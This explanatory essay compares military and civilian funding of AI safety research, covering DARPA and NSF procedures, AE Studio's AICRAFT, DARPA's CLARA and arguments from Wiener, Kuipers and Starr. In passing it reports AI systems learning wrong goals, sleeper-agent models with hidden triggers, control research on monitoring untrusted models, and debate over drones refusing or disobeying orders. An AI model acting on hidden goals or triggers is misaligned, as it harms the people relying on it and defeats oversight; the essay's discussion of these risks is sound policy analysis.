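# Military and Civilian Funding of AI Safety Research

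## How military and civilian money reaches AI safety research

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people have lost the ability to direct them. Governments fund part of it through defence ministries and their agencies (the defence channel), science agencies with no military mission (the civilian channel), and programmes that the two run jointly. The main American examples are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays mostly outside researchers to attempt high-risk projects for the Department of Defense (called the Department of War since September 2025), and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research in every field except medicine. Charities and AI companies also fund safety research, and the largest recent grant came from a charity.

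Alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. In a typical definition, the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. Funders often group alignment with three related subjects. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model in terms a person can follow. Control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design monitors and access limits so that it can do little damage. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* describes the third subject, adversarial robustness, as an AI system's ability to keep working as intended "under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary".

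Much of this work is dual use. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) uses the term for technology that suits both civilian and military purposes; other writers also apply it to results with both helpful and harmful applications. For example, a university group might find a training method that stops small, deliberate changes to an image from fooling the software that classifies it. A hospital could use the method to stop tampered files from fooling a program that reads chest scans, and an air force could use it to stop deceptive paint patterns from fooling a program that finds vehicles in drone footage.

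Military and civilian funders have long supported the same AI research. Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* traces the neural networks in today's military systems to university work by Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others, who had no clear military application in mind. The Department of Defense, the National Institutes of Health and NSF all funded that work. DARPA now treats this overlap as a reason to invest. According to its *AI Forge Report* (2026), attention to security and reliability steers the wider AI community toward capabilities that national security also needs. A project's topic alone therefore seldom shows who paid for it. Funders differ instead in who picks the problem, who judges the proposals, and what researchers agree to when they accept the money.

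### How a defence agency chooses a project

A DARPA programme usually starts when a single programme manager picks a problem and pitches it to the agency's leadership. The pitch has to answer the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, named after a former director. The first question is "What are you trying to do?", and the answer must not contain jargon. In the agency's Defense Sciences Office, managers generally hold the job for three to five years, according to Federal Times' *DARPA DSO director pitch us problems not solutions* (2017).

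Once the leadership approves, the manager writes a public call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. An internal instruction that DARPA (2024) issued to its staff lays out what happens next:

1. The manager recommends the reviewers and any outside subject experts.
2. Reviewers write a separate evaluation of each proposal. They need not rank proposals against one another.
3. The manager recommends the proposals that best meet the programme's objectives, taking into account the reviews, the available money and the balance of the programme.
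4. The director of the technical office makes the final decision, and may accept the recommendation, send it back, choose differently or withdraw the programme's funding altogether.

Reviewers in this system advise the manager, whose recommendation the instruction describes as an "independent judgment". A manager can therefore back an unusual idea they believe in. They can also leave a line of research they dislike out of the call for proposals.

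Every call must also include a relevance test, which requires a project to serve the funder's mission. DARPA requires at least three criteria: scientific and technical merit, contribution and relevance to the agency's mission, and realistic costs. Under the relevance criterion in DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a call that opened in June, a project should "bolster the national security technology base" and help create or prevent technological surprise. DARPA uses the same wording in other calls.

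That test is loose enough for alignment research to pass. The June call covers work to reduce "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests" in the same paragraph as trustworthy AI for "warfighters". Congress has at times set a much stricter test. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969, for example, required research to have a direct link to a specific military function.

The June call is office-wide, so researchers can also propose their own ideas, including ideas outside the listed themes if they promise a decisive advantage in information or computing. To screen ideas early, DARPA urges applicants to talk to a programme manager before writing anything, requires a short abstract, and accepts full proposals by invitation only.

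The terms of the award determine what researchers may do with their results. US policy defines fundamental research as science and engineering research whose results are ordinarily published and shared. Applicants say whether they think their project qualifies, but the government has "sole discretion" to decide. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, awards for fundamental research carry no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements. For other research, DARPA writes publication requirements and other limits into the agreement. Even for fundamental research, DARPA assesses senior staff for possible foreign influence before it makes a grant, separately from the scientific review.

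### How a science foundation chooses a project

Scientists funded by NSF can choose their own topics. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), written by the agency's acting head, separates "investigator-driven" funding, where researchers follow their curiosity without regard to practical application, from funding that NSF directs toward a national priority through milestones, prizes and challenges. For directed funding, Stone promises that NSF will set the objective and let scientists choose the method.

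NSF sends proposals to outside experts, and a programme officer weighs their advice before making a recommendation, according to the American Institute of Physics. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists two criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). The second is in a sense a relevance test, but applicants choose which benefit to claim, such as safer hospitals or safer drones. They may argue from national security but need not. NSF's statutory mission, quoted in its guide for applicants, includes "to secure the national defense". Successful applicants normally receive a grant and decide what to publish, and NSF expects them to publish their results.

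NSF, traditionally run by peer review, has moved some way toward DARPA's reliance on strong managers. It used to require at least three external reviewers for most grants. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that a December 2025 memo cut the number to two, and in some cases only one of them has to come from outside the foundation. According to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*, the change is meant to give programme officers more flexibility and speed up spending of the 2026 budget. Stone also plans to try "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel would have rejected.

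Civilian funding can be political too, which matters to anyone who prefers it for its independence. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules that would give political appointees approval power over grants and let agencies end active grants whenever their priorities changed. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF planned to adopt matching rules but dropped the plan in November, for the time being.

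### Budget categories and types of award

Military research money funds very different activities, which the US defence budget sorts into numbered categories. Category 6.1 is basic research, which seeks understanding without a specific application in view. Category 6.2 is applied research, which looks for ways to meet a recognised military need. Category 6.3 is advanced technology development, in which engineers build components or prototypes and test them in realistic conditions. Higher-numbered categories fund engineering and improving the systems that forces will use.

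In AI safety, a mathematician who studies how neural networks store concepts would draw on 6.1 money. A team that turns the theory into a tool for detecting when a target-recognition model relies on the wrong cue would draw on 6.2. Engineers who install the tool on an aircraft and test it in an exercise would draw on 6.3. An objection to weapons work applies strongly to the aircraft test and much less to the mathematics, so arguments about "defence funding" often go wrong when nobody names the category.

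The legal form of an award also affects how involved the government is in the research. The government uses a procurement contract to buy research for its own use, with agreed deliverables and under the full set of federal purchasing rules. It uses a grant to support a researcher for a public purpose, and mostly stays out of the work. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that agency staff take a substantial part in the project.

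Congress also allows the defence department to sign "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most of the standard rules and leave terms such as ownership of inventions open to negotiation. DARPA cites separate legal authorities for other transactions for research and for prototypes. The June 2026 call permits all of these forms, and DARPA, not the applicant, chooses among them.

Other transactions are flexible agreements that exist largely to attract companies that dislike government contracts. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regarded the Department of Defense as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred terms that were negotiated, quick and easy to revise as the work went on, so he recommends wider use of other transactions. His evidence concerns firms selling AI to the military, so it is weak evidence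 of what a university alignment group would want.

### The channels in 2026

Funders' published amounts cannot be combined into a meaningful total because they cover different periods and purposes, and because much relevant work goes under names such as "assured" or "trustworthy" AI.

The firmest figure for defence funding is the amount per project in *AI Forge*, a programme that DARPA developed with NSF and that covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Each project receives $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, according to a copy of the official notice on Govly, a site that tracks government contracts. Because NSF is a partner, even this money is not purely military.

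NSF's figures are far larger but much less specific. Its 2026 budget is about $8.75 billion, and in August it released funding calls worth over $1.5 billion for what Stone describes as core discovery research. The calls span the sciences, and the share that will go to AI safety depends on who applies and who wins funding.

The clearest civilian example is Britain's Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body under the science ministry. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

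Some of the money is private. The coalition of funders includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities, as well as Canadian and Australian government bodies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, which its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists as $7.5 million. The fund is not permanent. The UK government promised a second round in its February 2026 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

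A single charitable grant exceeds all of that. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million for alignment research, plus another $52 million if the new nonprofit hires well and needs the computing power. The head of Coefficient Giving called it the organisation's largest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift, the full sum is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. Companies and charities also pool money on a smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts their shared fund at just over $10 million, with more than $5 million of it going to 11 new grantees.

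AI companies' internal spending on safety may well be the largest channel, but there is no reliable figure to compare with the others. OpenAI describes its own investment as heavy. Resolution's staff write that $160 million will bring rigorous alignment research "(closer to)" an even footing with the leading companies, which suggests they think the companies spend more.

Neither military nor civilian government funding dominates AI safety research, which limits how much the choice between them matters. Public money matters most to university researchers whom charities and companies do not fund, and to work that no company has a reason to pay for.

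Some public funders are neither clearly military nor clearly civilian. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) applies DARPA's model to the needs of the US intelligence agencies and answers to the Director of National Intelligence, outside the defence department. The National Nuclear Security Administration is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons but belongs to the Department of Energy. Being part of a civilian department would do little to reassure a scientist who refuses weapons work. Both bodies are closer to defence funders than to NSF in how they handle secrecy.

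### Paying for research and buying a product

The largest sums linking the US military to AI companies pay for the use of AI, not for safety research. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the companies were to help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks, for national security missions. The official in charge spoke of "commercially available solutions".

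A buyer can demand reliability, and a supplier can learn something about safety while meeting that demand. But the contract pays for a working capability, and the company may keep any safety findings to itself. Counting these awards as safety funding would make defence funding of safety research look many times larger than it is. Citing them as proof that defence money corrupts safety research would also mistake purchases for research funding. Prototype agreements and 6.3 projects are harder to classify, and each has to be judged by what the government receives at the end.

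Leaving purchases aside, supporters and opponents of defence funding for safety research disagree on four questions. The first is whether the funder changes what researchers study, since a DARPA manager can shape a whole programme while an NSF applicant can propose a topic. The second is whether results reach the public, since the government alone decides which projects count as fundamental research. The third is who takes part, since some scientists refuse military money and security reviews may keep others out. The fourth is whether other countries, including rivals, will believe a safety finding that an American defence agency paid for.

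## The case for military funding

Much of the recent case for paying for alignment research with defence money comes from AE Studio, a software and AI research company of about 150 people in Los Angeles. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, argued for the idea in February 2025 and again that December, in a Wall Street Journal essay with his colleague Cameron Berg. AE Studio also markets its alignment research to defence agencies, so it stands to gain if officials agree. The case has four premises, any of which could fail while the others hold:

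1. Armed forces cannot rely on AI that behaves unpredictably, so they have their own reason to pay for alignment. In the words of Rosenblatt and Berg (2025), in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, "Military-grade reliability demands military-grade commitment to alignment research."
2. Defence budgets are far larger than anything charities can offer.
3. Defence agencies will back ideas that other funders find too risky. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, credits DARPA-style programmes with "big, high-risk bets that mainstream funders ignored".
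4. Armed forces will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help them, so a refusal to help makes military AI less safe.

AI companies also want reliable models, so supporters of military funding have to explain why the companies will not do enough alignment research on their own. Rosenblatt and Berg argue that companies work on what sells and neglect security problems that matter mainly to a military. They compare alignment to cryptography and semiconductor security, which the government funded because the market gave companies too little reason to. *Off Target* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), similarly argues that companies struggle to justify moving scarce staff and computing power into alignment while hundreds of billions of dollars in valuation depend on having the visibly better model. But CNAS wants the civilian NSF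 to help fill the gap, alongside DARPA and IARPA. Neglect by companies is a reason for public funding of any kind, so the case for military funding in particular has to rest on the four premises.

Rosenblatt also disputes the common belief that alignment slows developers down. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it because it made their products better. He lists ten papers with similar results, including one in which models trained to criticise wrong solutions became better at mathematics. Most of these papers concern accuracy and helpfulness, so they are weak evidence about hidden objectives or deception. The argument is also awkward for researchers who dislike weapons work, because alignment research that makes a model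 more capable makes a military model more capable too.

### AICRAFT

In March 2026 AE Studio invited applications to AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent), which lends machine learning engineers to alignment researchers. DARPA funds it as a "seedling", a small project that tests whether a larger one would be worthwhile. The program is based on AE Studio's hypothesis that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, while the United States has many more general machine learning engineers than alignment specialists.

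An applicant writes a 500-word abstract about a testable idea in alignment, control or interpretability. AE Studio planned to choose six people and run a two-week pilot with each. The researcher spends about two hours a week directing a managed engineering team, which does more than 60 hours of work and has cloud computing and access to leading models. The researcher receives $1,000 for about four hours of work in total. AE Studio then writes up the results and recommends promising pilots to DARPA for a possible three-month extension.

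AE Studio judges the proposals itself. When a prospective applicant asked what the judges believed about alignment and which published paper would have been competitive, AE Studio's representative preferred not to be specific and said the company wanted many kinds of ideas, especially ones that would otherwise go untested. That openness suits a search for unusual ideas, but the company judging the applications is also the advocate for the funding and the contractor for the work.

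Another reader asked whether AE Studio, the researcher or the government would own the results, and what hurdles stood in the way of publishing them. A final report is of limited use if the main product is a training algorithm or a way of filtering data, since other researchers would need the code. The "fundamental research" label does not by itself settle these questions, because the answers also depend on participants' subcontracts with AE Studio and on AE Studio's own agreement with DARPA.

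AE Studio expected to notify applicants by late April. Neither the names of the six researchers nor any pilot results appear to be public. In a July 2026 index of its work, AE Studio describes AICRAFT only as "Alignment research sprints with partner labs". It also lists a second DARPA-funded project, on detecting and removing "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. DARPA is evidently willing to fund work described as alignment research. It is still unknown whether two-week sprints produce anything useful. At best, 60 hours of engineering can show that an idea deserves a proper test.

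### CLARA and the programmes before it

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), a larger and more conventional DARPA programme, opened in February 2026. It aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning. Machine learning systems learn patterns from data, which makes them flexible but hard to check. Automated reasoning systems apply explicit logical rules, so they can supply a proof with each answer, but they work only in narrow areas. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), companies usually attach a reasoning component to a language model from outside, which gives weak assurance. CLARA researchers are supposed to build the logic into the way the model learns.

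*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) illustrates the programme's aim with a "kill web", a network of sensors, decision aids and weapons for finding and striking targets. One rule might be "don't target if too close to school bus". Grosof, the programme manager, wants such guardrails inside the model, where a person can read and correct them line by line. One possible benefit he lists is a system that "robustly follows intent", which is close to the definition of alignment.

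The main obstacle is computation. If a system has to reason about 600 true-or-false statements, a full table of their joint probabilities needs 2^600 entries, more than 10^180, which no computer could store. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2^10 entries, or 61,440. Much of CLARA's technical challenge is to find and exploit such structure. Grosof points to an earlier pilot in which a rule-based system produced about 100 times fewer false alarms than the mostly manual process it replaced, but that pilot dealt with bank regulations, which are already written as rules, unlike conditions on a battlefield.

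DARPA tests the teams against fixed targets. In the first phase, which lasts 15 months, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning, verify the outputs, and make no more errors than the best existing system. In the second phase, which lasts nine months, it must combine at least three kinds and learn from less data than existing systems need. Under DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), each team can receive up to $2 million for both phases, including computing costs. Teams propose their own unclassified test problems, which should be "relevant to the DARPA mission".

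CLARA is much clearer than AICRAFT about ownership. Teams must release their software under an open-source licence that permits commercial use, according to Granted AI's *DARPA Launches CLARA Program for High-Assurance AI Systems* (2026). A hospital or a foreign laboratory could therefore use the tools. After extending the proposal deadline, DARPA (2026) aimed to make awards by 16 June and start work on 22 June. It does not appear to have named the winning teams.

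DARPA has paid for related work for about a decade. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, funded models that could give users reasons for their outputs. A later programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, funded defences against inputs designed to fool a model. Researchers in both programmes released open-source tools that civilians can use.

Another programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), tested machine learning for air combat and studied whether pilots trusted it. Air Force test pilots flew jet trainers while sensors recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted an AI to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. In January 2023 the team also used simulators to measure what DARPA (2023) calls "pilot-agent alignment", which here includes the pilot's trust as well as the machine's goals. The team later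 tested AI in flight on an experimental jet, the X-62A. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had been "historically prohibited" in flight because of its high risk and the lack of independent control. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A had a switch to disengage the AI but did not have to use it.

ACE supports the claim that armed forces avoid systems they cannot trust. But the Air Force overcame its objection by adding a human who could switch the system off. This is a form of control rather than alignment, and it requires no understanding of the system's goals. A military can therefore get a good deal of predictability without funding alignment research.

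### Reliability for a commander and alignment in the wider sense

Armed forces have good reason to care about reliability. In 1991, a timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, according to CNAS. Such failures led to decades of investment in testing.

Misalignment is a different problem, and ordinary testing can miss it. CNAS describes an agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every training level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned the wrong goal, to go right, which produced the correct behavior throughout training. Greater capability usually helps an unreliable system, but it would make a targeting system with the wrong goal better at hitting the wrong targets. A military that understood this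 would want alignment research as well as more testing, so the first premise is sound as a claim about what armed forces ought to want.

What they want in practice is less clear. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy under which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The secretary ordered officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release and to measure how quickly they deploy AI. He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, since the secretary also asked for measures of "mission impact", but other evidence supports this criticism. In AI Now Institute's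 *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead with new frontier AI projects*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, notes that the department had cut its operational testing office in half.

DARPA opened CLARA a month after the secretary signed the strategy. It pays researchers to make AI more trustworthy, while the department's leadership tells everyone else not to wait for them. The military has a motive to fund alignment, but this competes with a motive to move fast, and in 2026 the secretary has backed speed.

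Even a military that took alignment seriously might define it narrowly. CNAS uses the word for systems that pursue their intended objectives, and notes that other writers also ask whether those objectives are good for society. The difference came up when a prospective applicant to DARPA's CLARA programme asked how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before a strike could include a school bus. DARPA replied that the programme concerns probabilities and how certain the system is about them. That answer is reasonable for a mathematics programme, but it leaves the moral threshold to whoever writes the rules. If they chose a bad threshold, a fully reliable system would still apply it.

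The narrow and wide senses overlap on many technical problems. Commanders and civilians both want models that have no hidden objectives, are not sleeper agents, and shut down when told to. The two senses differ on refusal and authority. CNAS counts "inappropriate whistleblowing attempts" as a military form of misalignment, and observes that armed forces need systems that will keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help to use force when authorised. The January strategy also calls for models free of company usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Rosenblatt and Berg want systems "reliably steerable toward American strategic objectives". A funder with that goal will give little help to a researcher who hopes to build models that refuse some orders from their own government.

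### Budgets and risky ideas

Armed forces could outspend charities on alignment, but there is little sign that they do. According to Granted AI, AI Forward, the DARPA initiative that includes CLARA, received $310 million in the 2025 budget, almost twice Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. However, AI Forward covers trustworthy AI in general, and it is unclear how much of its budget goes to alignment. At $2 million a team, DARPA would have to fund 80 CLARA teams to match the Resolution grant, and AICRAFT's stipends total only $6,000. Rosenblatt and Berg themselves complain that the Pentagon buys "raw AI firepower" without investing comparably in making it steerable. Their budget argument is about money the military might spend if they persuade it. Such money can also disappear when military priorities change, as university scientists discovered after 1969.

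The claim about risky ideas has better support. Most of the AI industry has bet on machine learning, and Grosof wants to turn that approach "inside-out" by putting logic at its core. But the advantage comes from the discretion DARPA gives its managers, which civilian funders can also grant. NSF's planned Golden Tickets are a small step in that direction. Rosenblatt acknowledges that "any robust federal or philanthropic effort" could take the same approach.

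### What a refusal changes

The AICRAFT announcement also drew a moral objection from a strongly anti-war reader, who argued that militaries are the worst possible actors to misuse AI and that aligning a system with a military makes it more dangerous. The reader thought a safe AI would also need firm principles of its own, such as peace and respect for the law.

Defenders of the project replied that AICRAFT uses 6.1 money, which funds basic science, and so resembles an NSF grant more than a weapons contract. They said the objections to it would also rule out all basic alignment research. They also argued that the Department of War will build AI regardless, and that if alignment researchers stay away, less skilled people will do the safety work. On this view, a researcher who refuses avoids personal complicity but makes the outcome worse. They called the idea of principles of peace a wish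 rather than a technical proposal.

The last reply is too hasty, because AI companies already write detailed specifications of whom a model should obey and what it must not do, then train models to follow them, as CNAS describes. The method is imperfect, but it is technical, and the disagreement is over who chooses the principles.

The comparison with NSF is fair in that AICRAFT is far from any weapon, but the 6.1 label does not describe the funder's purpose. CLARA is also 6.1 research, and DARPA lists the kill web first among CLARA's possible uses. A person could consistently object to the funder's purpose and still support civilian funding for the same research.

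The two main replies are also in tension. If AICRAFT is too basic to have any particular military use, declining to join it does little to make military AI less safe. If it will make military systems noticeably safer, it is closer to an application than the comparison with NSF suggests. Basic research can pay off years later, which eases the tension, but that benefit is much less certain than the defenders imply.

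Refusing military funding makes military AI less safe only if three conditions hold. First, the researcher must be hard to replace, which AE Studio's own account of scarce alignment specialists supports. Second, the work must depend on defence money, because if the researcher did the same project on a civilian grant and published it, the Department of War could still use the results. This condition is most likely to hold for the ideas AICRAFT was looking for, which have no other outlet. Third, the findings must reach the systems that soldiers use. The department increasingly uses models trained by commercial companies, and a 30-day deadline leaves little time to apply a new safety method after release. Rosenblatt and Berg's more direct remedy is to write alignment work into the companies' defence contracts.

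Alignment research may also change how much the military relies on AI. According to CNAS, agencies currently restrict what their systems can access and decide, and confidence in a system's alignment would justify giving it more data, a connection to command systems or direct internet access. Successful research would therefore make each system less likely to fail, but it would also lead the military to put AI in charge of more. This gives researchers a reason to refuse military funding if they think distrust is all that limits the military's use of AI. The January strategy suggests that distrust may not limit it for long, and researchers who believe that have a much stronger reason to accept the funding.

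## The case for keeping the work civilian

People who want AI safety research funded outside the military give four reasons. Scientists who refuse defence money argue that they share responsibility for what others do with their work. Critics of military influence on universities argue that research for the whole public should be chosen by a body accountable to it. Others worry that if the research succeeds, an AI system well aligned to a military chain of command may be dangerous to everyone outside it. Some safety engineers argue that defence use lowers the standards for what counts as "safety". Acting on any of these arguments requires a civilian funder with enough money, and in 2025 the White House tried to cut the budget of the main American one by more than half.

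### Responsibility for how others use the work

The best-known refusal came from Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had done military research during the Second World War. After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for the government, to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused publicly in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He believed that guided missiles could be used only to kill foreign civilians, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He would therefore decide for himself who received his ideas.

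Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere if it tried hard enough. In *Pure Science*, a column in an American socialist weekly, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

The letter is also awkward support for civilian funding. Wiener objected to handing over information, not to the source of a grant, and he planned to stop publishing work that "irresponsible militarists" could use. A civilian grant does not solve that problem, since NSF expects researchers to publish and missile engineers can read the journals. A year later, in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book on automatic control, Wiener (1948) accepted that scientists could not suppress the new technology, and that if they tried, the least responsible engineers would develop it. Defenders of AE Studio's project make much the same argument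 about alignment, but Wiener concluded that scientists should explain to the public where the research was heading and keep their own work to fields far from war, such as physiology.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who studies how people and robots learn their way around, objects to military funding itself. The University of Michigan page *Benjamin Kuipers* traces his stance to a postdoctoral year in 1977–78 that DARPA paid for. He recalls in The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War* that the only agency interested in supporting his research "wanted to build smart cruise missiles". He switched to AI in medicine and decided to take no military money.

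Kuipers grants that military agencies pay for valuable work, but he worries that successive grant renewals draw researchers into military applications. He describes a researcher who starts on a harmless project and hires students who depend on the grant. At the first renewal, the programme officer asks for the same research with a military example in the proposal. At the next, money for pure research is short, so the officer asks for work on an application. Later the researcher is visiting commanders to persuade them that the invention will help in the field. After a decade or two, in Kuipers's words, "you have become a different person". An interpretability researcher could similarly move from explaining a model's errors in general to explaining them in a targeting system.

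Kuipers describes colleagues' careers but does not count how many of them completed the shift he describes. But his argument, unlike Wiener's, favours a civilian funder, because the pressure comes from the agency that renews the grant. He turns down even harmless military grants because he regards refusal as "a testimony", which he told Trinity News "has to be clear and visible to be useful".

Other scientists refuse military funding because they do not want to improve the military's reputation. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist who has connected living rat neurons to robots, accepts that the Department of Defense may use his published results, but he does not want it to get any credit for them. Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019), in *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think About Where We Get*, explain that an agency can advertise the research it funds to make its other activities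 look more respectable. This is a realistic worry in AI safety, because the Department of War's leaders could cite CLARA as proof that they take alignment seriously while still putting speed first.

Potter also had an answer to the claim that basic research is too remote from weapons to matter. He kept a note on his bulletin board paraphrasing the philosopher John Passmore's argument that a scientist who takes navy research money is cheating if he knows the work will be useless to the navy, and must take responsibility for the outcome if he knows it will be useful. The dilemma is less troubling for a scientist who cannot tell whether the work will be useful, as is usual in basic research.

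The best reply to these scientists is that defence can be a legitimate purpose. Bryson (2016), in *Why I took military funding*, argues that any society has to secure its own continuation, partly by deterring attack. As a student, the physicist Douglas Osheroff helped make infrared observations of the centre of the galaxy for the US Air Force, which wanted a map of the background sky so that it could pick out incoming missiles. He told The Village Voice that he saw nothing wrong with such research. Thurston (1987), in *Military funding in mathematics*, reports that more than one person even criticised him on ethical grounds for declining military money for computing at Princeton.

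The moral argument gives a pacifist, or anyone who thinks a particular military's aims are wrong, a good reason to decline a military grant. It gives a government much less reason to keep defence agencies out of AI safety, because a government that maintains an army has already decided some military work is justified.

### Who should choose the research

People who have no objection to armed forces can still think that they should not choose research that everybody needs. Senator Mike Mansfield made a version of this argument in 1969, and critics at the University of Michigan revived it after the university announced a partnership in 2024 with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The university's science and technology policy programme argues that security agencies fund academic work that looks unrelated to weapons because they expect it to serve their missions one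 day (University of Michigan STPP, 2026). It also expects the partnership to militarise scientific computing at the university by changing what researchers choose to work on.

AI can harm people in many ways that have nothing to do with war. Suppose a researcher wants to know why chatbots agree with patients who describe dangerous ideas about their own treatment. A DARPA manager would be right to reject the project as irrelevant to defence, but an NSF applicant can present it as a benefit to public health. If defence agencies paid for most AI safety research, such problems could go unstudied even if every manager made sound decisions.

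The danger grows with the military's share of the funding. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981) calculates that the Pentagon controlled 45% of federal research and development spending directly, and well over half once military projects in other agencies' budgets were included. Defence agencies provide a far smaller share of AI safety funding today, so the argument is mostly a warning about what could happen if they spent as much as Rosenblatt and Berg want.

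But civilian agencies have agendas too. Bretl and colleagues point out that NSF created its National Robotics Initiative partly to influence researchers, and an assessment of the initiative found that 22% of the co-author pairs it funded were new. They think the influence was largely good, but they see no reason to expect any funder to leave a field unchanged. Civilian and military money also mix. According to Science for the People, NSF offered Berkeley $8.9 million for microelectronics research around 1981, but only as part of a joint project with a $7.9 million DARPA contract.

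NSF answers to the president and Congress, not to everyone American AI may affect, and least of all to people in other countries. But it can accept more kinds of reasons for doing research than a defence agency can. That is a good argument for a large civilian channel, though it does not rule out a defence channel alongside it. The two would compete mainly for people. If alignment specialists are as scarce as AE Studio believes, each one who joins a defence project is unavailable for civilian work, at least for a time.

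### AI that obeys a chain of command

A system that does what its user intends is reassuring if the user is a nurse, but less so if the user is a general and the system controls weapons. Wiener saw a similar problem in the atomic bomb, because he thought the scientists who built it had put "unlimited powers" in the hands of the people they least trusted to use them.

An officer who orders troops to fire on a peaceful crowd needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse, as soldiers are legally required to do when an order is plainly criminal. If the officer instead commands armed drones that reliably carry out every authorised instruction, nobody else has to agree. Better alignment, in the narrow sense of following instructions, therefore makes a massacre more likely to succeed, whether the victims are foreigners or the officer's fellow citizens.

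But a weapon that disobeys its commanders is dangerous too. Elected governments control armies through the chain of command, and a drone that ignored a ceasefire order could restart a war. A system that refuses only unlawful orders would have to recognise them reliably, even in confusing situations and when people try to deceive it. Researchers would need to solve much of the alignment problem to build such a system.

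A military AI system that obeys its operators can still be unsafe for others. Someone also has to decide which orders it must refuse, and outsiders need a way to check that it will refuse them. Civilian funding does not resolve either problem. If an NSF grant pays for a better way to make models follow instructions, the method will work for military users as well as civilian ones.

The choice of funder matters more for research on limiting how AI can be used, such as how to train a model to refuse certain orders, require several people's approval for a dangerous action, or let an outside inspector test for a hidden loyalty to one commander. Armed forces have some reason to support this work because they are bound by the laws of war and fear rogue officers. They have much less reason to fund research that would constrain their own leaders. Civilian funders are more likely to fund it, although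 they answer to the same government.

### Safety thresholds

The argument about standards comes from safety engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology during the Cold War and draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of formal risk analysis who worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial reactors. Starr thought engineers should estimate how often a system would fail and whom it would harm, and society should decide how much risk to tolerate. He thought a country where technical experts made both judgements showed signs of autocracy.

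Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. One adds up the total, so that 365 people disabled for a day each count the same as one person disabled for a year. The other treats the single person's year as worse, because each further day harms that person more. Starr thought democracies used a mixture of the two, while autocracies and military organisations gave too much weight to the total. A commander who accepts a few civilian deaths for a faster victory is reasoning this way.

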